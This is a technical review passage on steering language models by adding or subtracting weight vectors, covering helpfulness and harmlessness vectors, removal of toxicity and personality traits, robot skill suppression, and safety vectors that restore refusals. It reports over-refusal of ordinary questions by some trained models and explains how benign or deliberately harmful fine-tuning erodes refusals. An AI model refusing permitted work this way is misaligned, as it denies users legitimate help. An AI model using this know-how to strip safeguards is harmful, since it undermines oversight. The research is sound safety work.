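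Subtraction also can't separate the trait from anything that always accompanies it. If sycophantic answers are consistently longer than frank ones, the vector will include length too. The opposite trait may also bring habits of its own. Training a model to avoid sycophancy might make it rude, in which case adding the contrastive vector would reduce rudeness as well as increase sycophancy.

### Preference Vectors

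Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used this construction to make models both more helpful and less harmful. Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which human annotators compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and included about 74,000 training examples. They first fine-tuned their base models, Mistral-7B and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, to follow instructions.

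They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$. For a prompt $x$, let

$$D(\theta) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ the probability under the frozen base model. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta D(\theta))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. To train the opposed model, Liang and colleagues simply swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. This takes no new data, and it gives both runs exactly the same questions and answers.

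There were four runs for each base model: helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. Subtracting within each pair gives one vector for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and the edited model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_1(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}) + \eta_2(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

The main results use a value of 1 for both coefficients. The edited models are compared with several others, including two trained with methods based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly. Reward Soup trains a model for each goal and averages their weights, while Safe-RLHF maximizes helpfulness under a limit on harm. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10, and a pair of preference models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF also scored them, though those scores have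 no natural scale.

| Base model | Method | Helpful, preference model | Harmless, preference model | Helpful, GPT-4o | Harmless, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reward Soup | 0.46 | 4.76 | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe-RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preference Vector | 1.39 | 3.59 | 5.64 | 7.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 |
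| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe-RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference Vector | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Reward Soup | −1.81 | 2.90 | 4.90 | 8.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Safe-RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Preference Vector | 1.34 | 2.47 | 4.97 | 7.36 |

The weight edits gave the highest helpfulness on all three base models, according to both graders. They were less harmless than Reward Soup every time, and the gap was large on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the preference model scored them 3.25 and Reward Soup 5.57. Liang and colleagues describe the harmlessness of the two methods as comparable, which overstates how close they were. Two simpler DPO baselines scored much lower on harmlessness, between −1.6 and −0.2.

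Human rankings were consistent with these results. Liang and colleagues had volunteers rank the answers of four models. The edited model beat its rivals 78% of the time on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, compared with 38% and 59% for Reward Soup. The volunteers were computer science and engineering students with research experience in machine learning, and each question set had only ten questions, so these percentages are rough.

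Part of the harmlessness of the RLHF models came from refusing too much. On 817 ordinary factual questions, GPT-4o classified 19% of the larger Llama's answers as refusals with Reward Soup, 21% with Safe-RLHF and 10% with the preference vectors. Models with the preference vectors could be overcautious too. When asked to design escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store, a model with both vectors replied that one cannot design a game involving cruelty, even a simulated one. The same model with only the helpfulness vector suggested looking for an unguarded exit.

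The four DPO runs took 4 hours in total on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 31 hours for Reward Soup and 19 for Safe-RLHF. The user can change the coefficients after training. As the coefficients varied between −1 and 1, helpfulness and harmlessness moved smoothly in the expected directions. The scores peaked at around 1, so Liang and colleagues used that value.

The contrastive vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two goals partly agree, which would explain why pursuing one did little harm to the other. The overlap also means that subtracting an opposed model did not isolate a single trait. The helpfulness vector still contains something that makes answers more harmless, or at least something that annotators rewarded in both comparisons.

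### What the opposed model contributes

Swapping the labels turns $D$ into $-D$. At the start of training the model equals the base model, so $D = 0$, and the gradients of the two losses are

$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla D \qquad\text{and}\qquad +\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla D$$

The first steps of the two runs are therefore opposite if they use the same examples. If $\nabla D$ never changed as the weights moved, the runs would stay opposite, apart from a small effect of weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. The opposed model would then be $\theta_0 - \tau_+$, and the difference between the two models would be $2\tau_+$, so one could skip the second run and double the coefficient on $\tau_+$.

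In practice the runs were not mirror images. Liang and colleagues measured these cosines between the task vectors of opposed models:

| Base model | Helpful and unhelpful | Harmless and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.65 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.71 | −0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Repeating the training with different random seeds gave contrastive vectors with cosines of about 0.98 or higher, so random variation between runs can't explain the departure from −1. The two directions of training must have differed systematically, which means the first-order approximation is not accurate here even though the learning rate was only one millionth.

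By the same algebra, again assuming equal lengths, the contrasting part accounts for 73% to 86% of the squared length of these vectors, compared with at most 35% for the personality vectors. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues rewards the style of every dialogue, whether its speaker is outgoing or shy. DPO rewards only what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one, so a style common to both has little influence, and the second model has less to cancel.

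An ablation on the preference models seems to show that the opposed models help anyway. Liang and colleagues compared the full vectors with versions that used only the helpful and harmless models, minus the base model:

| Base model | Helpful, without opposed models | Helpful, with them | Harmless, without opposed models | Harmless, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
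| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

The full vectors scored higher in all six comparisons, but they are also longer. The difference between two equally long vectors is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$ times as long as either one, or between 1.7 and 1.85 times here. Both versions used a coefficient of 1, so the full version was a bigger edit. The right control would be the one-model version at a coefficient of about 1.8, but Liang and colleagues report no such test.

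The figures for the smallest Llama suggest that the control might have done well. The model's harmlessness score was −2.27 before any edit. The one-model version raised it by 4.24 points and the full version by 5.86, a 38% larger gain from an edit perhaps 80% longer. The effect may level off as the edit grows, and the one-model vector might cause more side effects at a higher coefficient. Still, the ablation doesn't show whether the full version did better because of its direction or its length, so it is weak evidence for training a second model.

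A test with a different training method shows how the subtraction can go wrong. Liang and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most RLHF, and repeated the training with three seeds on the larger Llama. They report the average cosine between vectors from different seeds:

| Training method | Helpful minus base | Unhelpful minus base | Helpful minus unhelpful |
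|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| PPO | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.257 |

Each PPO model was fairly reproducible, but the difference between opposed models was not. The results for harmlessness were similar. Liang and colleagues attribute this to PPO's sensitivity to noise in the reward, but that alone wouldn't make the difference so much less reproducible than either model. More likely, the opposed PPO runs had learned mostly the same thing. Subtraction removed this shared, reproducible part, while the random parts of the two runs did not cancel. If the vectors are equally long and the random parts independent, the cosines imply that the reproducible contrast made up only about 2% of the squared length of each PPO vector.

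The PPO differences still had strong effects. On the larger Llama, they raised both preference scores above those of the DPO version, but the model also refused 70% of the ordinary factual questions. The scores came from a single run, so it is unclear whether another seed would produce the same behavior. Comparing contrastive vectors across seeds is worth the effort, particularly when the opposed models are similar.

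### The recipe for contrastive weight steering

Swapped labels require human comparisons, which don't exist for most traits. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in November 2025, trains on answers written by the model itself. The settings and coefficients given here come from Perin and colleagues, who reimplemented the method as a baseline for their own, and may differ from the original.

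For each trait, Perin and colleagues began with 20 questions, five system prompts that induce the trait, and five that suppress it. They paired every question with every system prompt, which gave 100 prompts of each kind, and the model answered each prompt ten times. This produced 1,000 answers meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to avoid it. The judge model scored every answer for coherence and for the trait. They discarded answers with a coherence score below 50, answers to inducing prompts with a trait score below 50, and answers to suppressing prompts with a trait score of 50 or more.

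Next they fine-tuned two copies of the model, one on each filtered set. Both runs used LoRA with a rank of 32 on all linear layers and also trained the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens to activations and activations back to token probabilities. A run lasted at most 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. With eight examples per step on a single GPU, that is at most 800 examples, less than one pass over 1,000 answers. Every 20 steps they evaluated and saved the model. They stopped a run when two evaluations brought no improvement, and then went back to its best version. Finally, they subtracted the second model from the first and added the difference to the base model with a coefficient $k$:

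$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + k(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

Self-generated answers should keep the shared part small. The base model writes both sets of answers to the same questions, so there is little new style to learn. The personality dialogues came from other sources, so each run had more to learn besides the trait. The system prompts can still confound the result. If a prompt that asks for evil answers mostly produces theatrical villainy, the vector will include that theatrical style. The method also works only for traits that the model can already show on request.

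Training in this way requires two extra models, although the same filtered answers are enough to compute a steering vector from activations without any training. An experiment outside language models shows why training may capture more. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes, then tried to make it take the upper one more often. Where the routes split, the network's input is the same whichever route it takes next, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. Averaging over whole trajectories gives a nonzero vector, but it mostly reflects the positions after the choice. Adding this vector left the probability of the upper route at 0.41, compared with 0.43 without it, while fine-tuning raised the probability to 0.86. Fine-tuning succeeded because it uses the gradient of the chosen action,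 which differs between the routes even where the activations are identical.

The example is extreme. In a language model, the system prompt and the words already written affect the activations, so the activation difference between sycophantic and frank answers is rarely exactly zero. The example still shows that an activation difference can reflect the consequences of a choice without containing its cause.

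### Details that affect the cancellation

Early stopping is one of two features of the reimplementation that could leave part of the shared change in the vector. If the trait-inducing run ends at step 100 and the other reverts to its checkpoint from step 40, the vector will resemble the one in the last row of the table, where one run was halved. Using the same number of steps for both runs would avoid this but cause some overfitting.

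The other is LoRA. For one weight matrix, and apart from a constant, the contrastive vector is

$$B_+A_+ - B_-A_-$$

which can have a rank of up to 64 when each update has a rank of 32. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. With plain gradient descent, a first step of size $\varepsilon$ changes $B$ by $-\varepsilon GA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, so the weights change by

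$$-\varepsilon\,GA^\top A$$

The factor $A^\top A$ keeps only 32 of several thousand input directions. If the two runs start from different random values of $A$, they keep different directions, and even an identical $G$ will produce weight changes that mostly don't cancel. Each run would still teach the model roughly the same style, so the effects on behavior could cancel to first order. But the leftover weight changes would still lengthen the trait vector, and with large coefficients the higher-order effects may matter. Starting both runs from the same $A$ removes the problem. Perin and colleagues don't list the random seed among their settings.

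They also tested a one-model task vector, trained on the trait-inducing answers alone. This run made five passes over its data at five times the learning rate, and they don't mention a sweep over its coefficient. Any difference in the results could come from the longer training, the coefficient or the missing opposed model, so the test doesn't work as a second ablation of the opposed model.

### Choosing the coefficient

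For the contrastive vectors, Perin and colleagues tried eleven coefficients, 1 and every even number from 2 to 20, and applied their usual coherence threshold. They settled on these values:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4 | 14 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 18 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 10 |

A coefficient of 18 moves the model 18 times the distance between its two fine-tuned versions, whereas Liang and colleagues found the best results at around 1. The short training runs explain part of that gap, but not why Qwen needed coefficients about three times as large as Llama's, since both models had the same training settings. Qwen may have needed larger ones because it shows the traits less strongly on request. Its average scores under trait-inducing prompts were between 65 and 80, compared with 92 to 98 for Llama, so the filter probably left it with fewer and milder examples.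 The models may also differ in how much a given change in the weights affects them.

The reported trait score is probably a little too high, because it is the highest one in the sweep that meets the coherence threshold. Choosing the coefficient on one set of questions and reporting the score on another would remove this bias, which may be larger for methods with more settings to try.

A sweep may also reveal no good range of intermediate strengths. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reimplements contrastive weight steering for refusal, using LoRA on every linear projection of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. The goal was to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The paper describes an abrupt change in the results over coefficients from 0.5 to 2.5, while a version that changed fewer weights responded smoothly. The smooth curves for personality and helpfulness therefore don't guarantee smooth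 curves for other traits, and a sweep with widely spaced coefficients could miss the useful values.

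## Subtracting a trait vector

To remove a trait by subtraction, one trains a copy of the model to show more of the trait, then adds the resulting task vector $\tau$ to the base model with a negative coefficient. The main advantage is that this requires only examples of the unwanted behavior, not examples of the desired behavior.

Subtracting a trait vector produces weights, $\theta_0-\tau$, that no training run has produced, so only tests can show how the model behaves. The tests must also cover behavior that should stay the same, because subtraction can also remove something wanted, such as the effects of safety training.

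### Toxic text in GPT-2

The method comes from an experiment by Ilharco and colleagues on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on online comments rated above 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity in the Civil Comments dataset, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Each version of the model generated 1,000 texts that began "I don't care if this is controversial," and a classifier called Detoxify flagged the toxic ones.

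They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check for damage. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
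| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

Subtraction cut the share of toxic texts to a sixth of its original level, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Ilharco and colleagues tried coefficients in steps of 0.1, up to a full subtraction, and kept the largest edit whose perplexity stayed within 0.5 of the original. Because they fixed that limit in advance, the rise is weak evidence of how much perplexity had to increase to reduce toxicity this far.

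Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights to make toxic comments less likely. It got the best toxicity score, with no toxic texts, but only by destroying the model's ability to predict language. A gentler version might have done better. When Ilharco and colleagues moved the weights of image classifiers only part of the way toward the gradient-ascent model, they got a better trade-off than with negation. They don't report the same test for GPT-2.

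Fine-tuning on comments rated below 0.2 is the more practical alternative, but it did worse than subtraction on both measures. It produced 18 toxic texts out of 1,000, compared with 8 for subtraction, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. Subtraction also benefited from a tuned coefficient.

The effect was weaker in smaller models. Subtraction reduced toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, a random vector lowered the rate to 3.2%, so little of the reduction is clearly due to the direction of the edit. Perplexity rose by only 0.1 in that model, so the search probably stopped at its upper limit, subtracting the full vector, and a larger edit might have worked better.

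GPT-2 rarely wrote toxic text before subtraction, even after a provocative opening. Removing a trait that a model shows strongly may be harder. In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction removed more of a skill when fine-tuning had improved it more. Fine-tuning their largest CLIP model on traffic signs raised accuracy from 50.6% to 99.3%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 6.5%. Fine-tuning on scene recognition raised accuracy less, from 68.3% to 82.4%, and subtraction lowered it only to 50.8%. They suggest that training a model on something it already does well gives a less clear direction to reverse. If so, training a very sycophantic model to be more sycophantic would produce a poor vector for removing its sycophancy.

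### Whether subtraction gives the opposite trait

If a vector contained only a trait, subtracting it should produce the opposite trait. Sun and colleagues tested this by subtracting each of their ten personality vectors from Llama 3.1 with a coefficient of −1. The questionnaire scores, from 1 to 5, were:

| Dimension | Base model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
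| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait score every time, as expected. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score, but in their own results all ten edited models scored below the base model. The clearest failure was for neuroticism, where subtracting the low-trait vector should have made the model more anxious but lowered its neuroticism score to 1.75, below the 2.20 of the model they had trained to be calm.

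The vectors do carry some information about direction, since subtracting the low-trait vector left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait vector on every dimension. For openness, subtracting the low-trait vector lowered the score by 0.80, and subtracting the high-trait vector lowered it by 1.96. The common drop is the average of the two, 1.38, and the directional effect is the 0.58 by which each differs from that average. Across the five dimensions, the common drop averages about 1.0 points and the directional effect only 0.45.

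Sun and colleagues attribute this, and the disclaimers about having no feelings, to the conversational habits that all ten vectors share. The interview prompt told the model to imagine it was a real person, so the disclaimers also suggest that the edited models followed instructions less well. The disclaimers probably lowered the trait scores. GPT-4o was told to score a reply 1 if it didn't show the trait at all and 3 if it was neutral, and a reply that denies having feelings shows no sign of extraversion or anxiety.

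A low score after subtraction may mean only that the model has become too bland to show any trait. The same problem can affect other traits, including evil, hallucination and sycophancy, whose vectors Perin and colleagues subtracted. Subtracting a contrastive vector, made from a matching high and low pair, should avoid much of this problem, but Sun and colleagues report no tests of this, or of subtracting a vector at less than full strength.

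### Separating the shared part before subtracting

Another remedy is to subtract only the part of a toxic vector that the method in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* classes as unique. The method compares weight changes one matrix at a time. Let $W_1$ be the change that toxic training made to a matrix and $W_2$ the change from some other training. The singular value decomposition $W_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$ gives the output directions that each change affects, as the columns of $U_i$. The matrix

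$$P_i = U_iU_i^\top$$

projects onto those directions. A direction that both changes affect passes through $P_1P_2$ untouched, so it is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction that only one of them affects shrinks to zero.

Suppose a layer has three outputs. Toxic training changed the weights for outputs 1 and 2, and chat training changed the weights for outputs 2 and 3. Only output 2 remains after both projections, so the toxic change to output 2 counts as shared, and the change to output 1 counts as unique to toxicity.

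Real vectors never line up exactly, so the method counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85. For two vectors this corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. With $P_{\text{shared}}$ as the projection onto the shared directions, the unique part is

$$W_1^{\text{unique}} = W_1 - P_{\text{shared}}W_1$$

This definition of "shared" is rather crude. It ignores $V_i$, which describes the inputs that trigger a change, so two updates that affect the same outputs in response to entirely different inputs still count as overlapping. It also ignores the size of each change. If a square matrix has full rank, $P_i$ is the identity, so comparing two of them would classify everything as shared and leave nothing to subtract. Full fine-tuning usually produces such matrices. The method presumably discards small singular values, but the paper gives no cutoff.

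The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B. They made one toxic vector from ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated hateful and harmless statements, and another from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings taken from the web. They then removed from both vectors whatever they shared with a pool of public Llama 2 models, including general chat models and models trained on physics problems, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. The control tasks were GSM8K, MMLU, hard reasoning problems and a multilingual question-answering test.

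| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.1% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1% | 17.3% | 31.5% |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1% | 5.9% | 34.2% and 34.7% |
| Model Surgery | 39.9% | 5.2% | 34.9% |

The control average for the unique part has two values because each of the two toxic vectors had its own edited model. Model Surgery, a competing method, trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to decide which weights to change.

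Subtracting the unique part reduced toxicity more than subtracting the whole vector and did less damage. The "47% toxicity reduction" in the abstract is a drop of 47 percentage points on ToxiGen, a relative drop of 59%. The paper's claim that ordinary task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively fits the ToxiGen results but not those on RealToxicityPrompts, where subtracting the whole vector cut toxicity by two-thirds.

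The decomposition may not explain the whole gap between the two kinds of subtraction. The researchers took baseline results from the Model Surgery paper, and it is unclear whether these included plain subtraction. If they did, the two toxic vectors came from different training runs. The table also gives only one coefficient for each method, and a different coefficient would change the tradeoff between toxicity and damage.

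A test that changed only the pool provides better evidence. As the subtraction grew stronger, the control scores fell fastest when the pool held just two chat models and least when it held all of them. This is what one would expect if the comparison removes general language ability from the toxic vector.

### An audit in robot-control models

Average scores can hide the complete loss of one ability. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses by testing every other skill after each subtraction. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The main tests covered ten tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove.

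They started from a model that already had a success rate of at least 95% on each of the ten tasks. For each task, they also trained a specialist from an earlier model that had learned none of them, then subtracted the earlier model's weights from the specialist's to get the vector. This avoids the problem Ilharco and colleagues identified, because each vector comes from a run in which the skill improved a great deal. It also tests whether subtraction can remove a skill the model has, which the theorem by Li and colleagues left open.

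With a coefficient of −1, five of the ten subtractions suppressed the target skill to 15% success or less and left the other nine skills with 44% to 65% of their original success. Three failed to suppress the target, and two of these, subtracting the vectors for turning on the stove and for putting the bowl on it, had no effect on the target task. The remaining two reduced success on all ten skills to zero.

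For the five skills that subtraction could suppress, Wang and colleagues chose a coefficient for each by trial, then tested again from new starting positions:

| Skill subtracted | Coefficient | Success at that skill | Average success retained on other skills | Success at the worst other skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | −0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | −1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
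| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | −1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | −1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | −1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All five edits still suppressed the target skill at the new positions, but four also eliminated at least one unrelated skill. In the last row, the robot at −1.0 still put the cream cheese in the bowl in 15% of trials and retained 64% of its success on other tasks. Going to −1.25 eliminated the remaining 15%, but also nearly all of the robot's success on other tasks.

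Part of the damage comes from making a large edit in any direction. In an early test on four skills, a random vector as long as the middle-drawer vector reduced success at the top-drawer task from 95% to 40% and at the wine bottle task from 100% to 85%. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector reduced success at these tasks to 0% and 15%, respectively. Subtraction also eliminated the skill of opening the middle drawer, while adding the vector halved success at it.

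Results also varied between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer specialist three times with the same settings, changing only the order of the data. With a coefficient of −1, robots running the edited models opened the drawer in 0%, 70% and 5% of trials. A coefficient that works for one vector may therefore fail for another made with the same settings.

Subtracting two skills at once left the remaining skills at 10% success, and subtracting three or more left the robot unable to do anything, even though the coefficients were reduced to keep the total edit about the same length. Edits that remove traits successfully on their own may not work together.

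These figures may not carry over to language models. A robot has to get a long series of movements right, and each error changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can add up to failure. A language model also builds on its own earlier output, but a slightly worse sentence rarely ruins an answer. Subtracting a trait may therefore do less damage to a language model's other behavior. The trait may also be harder to eliminate than a robot skill, because any sufficiently disruptive edit will break the skill.

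Training on examples of the skills to keep can reduce the damage to them. In a comparison of ways to remove the middle-drawer skill, average success on the other nine skills was 73.9% after subtraction and 88.3% after a method that trained against the target skill while continuing to train on the others. Subtraction doesn't need examples of the other skills and takes less than a second once the vector exists.

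### Erased or only hidden

The robot that could no longer open the middle drawer also failed under three rewordings of the instruction, so the edit affected more than the original wording. Wang and colleagues then retrained it on the drawer task. After 250 steps it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, while the earlier model with no training on any of the tasks still failed every time. They interpret the fast recovery as a sign that subtraction had masked the skill without erasing it.

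The comparison isn't quite fair, because the edited model still had much of its ability at other kitchen tasks, while the earlier model had to learn robot control from scratch. A model trained on only the other nine tasks would be a better reference. Wang and colleagues trained one to compare removal methods, but they don't report how quickly it learns to open the drawer. Without that result, the experiment shows that a little retraining can restore a suppressed behavior, but not that the behavior was still stored in the weights.

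### What predicts the damage

The angle between two task vectors did not predict whether subtracting one would harm the other's skill. Across 56 pairs of kitchen skills, the correlation between the size of the cosine and the damage was −0.03. Wang and colleagues also found that nearly orthogonal vectors can still interfere with each other. In four sets of robot tasks, the vectors had average cosines of only 0.013 to 0.014, but average success on the other skills after subtraction ranged from 6% to 62%.

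Overlap between the skills is a more plausible explanation. In one set, every task consists of picking up an object and placing it in a basket. Subtraction suppressed three of the four skills tested there, but success on the other tasks averaged only 6%. The average was 12% in another set, which has long tasks built from shared steps. Wang and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since they did not measure the overlap. If it is right, subtracting sycophancy would mostly damage similar behavior, such as willingness to accept a correction, and an arithmetic test would miss that damage.

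They had more success in predicting which skills subtraction can suppress. They subtract a small fraction of the vector, measure how far the model's activations shift, and divide the average shift on the target skill's inputs by the average shift on other skills' inputs. Across the ten kitchen skills, this alignment score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with suppression. The score doesn't predict damage to other skills, and it failed to predict suppression on a set of tasks that differ in where objects are placed. The only skill that subtraction fully suppressed there had the lowest score.

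## Safety as a weight vector, added or removed

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in 16 models they had fine-tuned on ordinary material such as math problems, code and medical text. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of them. Training on code lowered the rate from 78% to 14% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but barely lowered it in a slightly larger Qwen model.

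Adding a safety vector can quickly restore refusals in a model that has lost them. The vector is the weight difference between a safety-trained model and a counterpart without that training.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

The simplest way to get a safety vector is to subtract a pretrained model's weights from those of the chat model made from it. The result also includes helpfulness training, because RLHF and DPO usually train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time. Adding this vector to a fine-tuned chat model, which has probably kept most of its helpfulness, would change far more than its refusals. Subtracting it from the original chat model would undo instruction-following training as well as safety training.

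Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, avoided this with a method called RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). They fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model to answer harmful questions and used this deliberately unaligned copy as the counterpart:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The unaligned copy still follows instructions, so most of the helpfulness cancels. Adding the result is the same as subtracting a trait vector for harmful compliance. The result also contains the reverse of any style the copy learned from its harmful answers.

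Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful change $\tau_{\text{task}}$ and removes some amount $\lambda$ of the safety vector. Adding the vector back with a coefficient $\gamma$ then gives

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

The loss of safety disappears if $\gamma = \lambda$. In practice $\lambda$ is unknown, and the experiments used $\gamma = 0.5$ for every model. The equation also assumes that harmless training weakens refusals along the same direction as deliberately harmful training. If it doesn't, adding the vector may still restore refusals, but it would do so with a new change on top of the old one.

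### How much safety RESTA restored

To test the method, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. It covers 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their usage policies, each with five subcategories of ten questions. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one each on Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, code and math problems, then had GPT-4 judge which answers were harmful. They also tried DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across the five fine-tuning datasets. HarmfulQA is an older test set on different topics.

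| Model | CATQA, LoRA | CATQA, full fine-tuning | HarmfulQA, LoRA | HarmfulQA, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 2.18% | 2.18% | 1.53% | 1.53% |
| After fine-tuning | 33.57% | 22.16% | 18.21% | 10.60% |
| Safety vector added | 13.22% | 4.68% | 5.85% | 1.54% |
| DARE, then safety vector added | 12.17% | 4.34% | 5.44% | 2.16% |

On CATQA, the safety vector alone reversed about 65% of the increase in harmful answers after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning. The unaligned copy was trained on almost a fifth of CATQA's questions, so CATQA isn't a clean test, but the results on HarmfulQA are at least as good, so the overlap can't explain the improvement. The vector worked less well on a Chinese translation of CATQA, where it lowered harmful answers after LoRA from 55% to 38%, still above the original model's 15%.

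The repair slightly lowered scores on the tasks the models had learned, by an average of 2.4% of their value after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

Later tests by other groups were less favorable. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA to a Llama 3.1 model they had fine-tuned to classify news articles. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, and it refused only 51% of the harmful instructions in the AdvBench test set. Seth and colleagues tried RESTA on a Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on medical consultations. The medical training had lowered the model's refusals on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. RESTA raised them only to 60.0%, and refusals on AdvBench fell from 81.5% to 76.5%.

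The medical result may not be a fair test of RESTA. Seth and colleagues appear to have made their safety vector by training a chat model further on preferences for both helpful and harmless answers, a mixture RESTA is meant to avoid. In their tests, plain addition of the vector at a coefficient of 0.2 raised HarmBench refusals to 72.0%, but adding it at full strength cut them to 13.5%. The full-strength edit had broken the model, which scored 20.7% on a four-option medical exam, below the 25% expected from guessing.

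### Editing weights and then activations

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, combined a weight edit with activation steering. For the weight edit, they trained a model on harmful answers and subtracted its starting weights from its trained weights to get a harm vector. They kept the 10% of the vector's entries with the largest magnitude, set the others to zero, and subtracted the trimmed vector from the weights of the model they wanted to make safer.

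For the second step, they paired each of about 30 harmful questions with a safe answer and a harmful one. They recorded the edited model's activations for each pair and used the main direction of the differences as a steering vector. While the model runs, they add this vector to the activations at every layer and token, then rescale the activations to their original length.

Each step also ran on its own. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that produced an unsafe answer, according to GPT-4:

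| Edit | Llama 2 chat | Mistral instruct | WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.81% | 60.96% | 79.62% |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.73% | 63.08% | 50.77% |
| Largest 10% of harm vector subtracted | 12.88% | 39.81% | 51.35% |
| Activation steering alone | 14.62% | 44.23% | 79.62% |
| Largest 10% subtracted, then steering | 6.15% | 24.23% | 37.69% |

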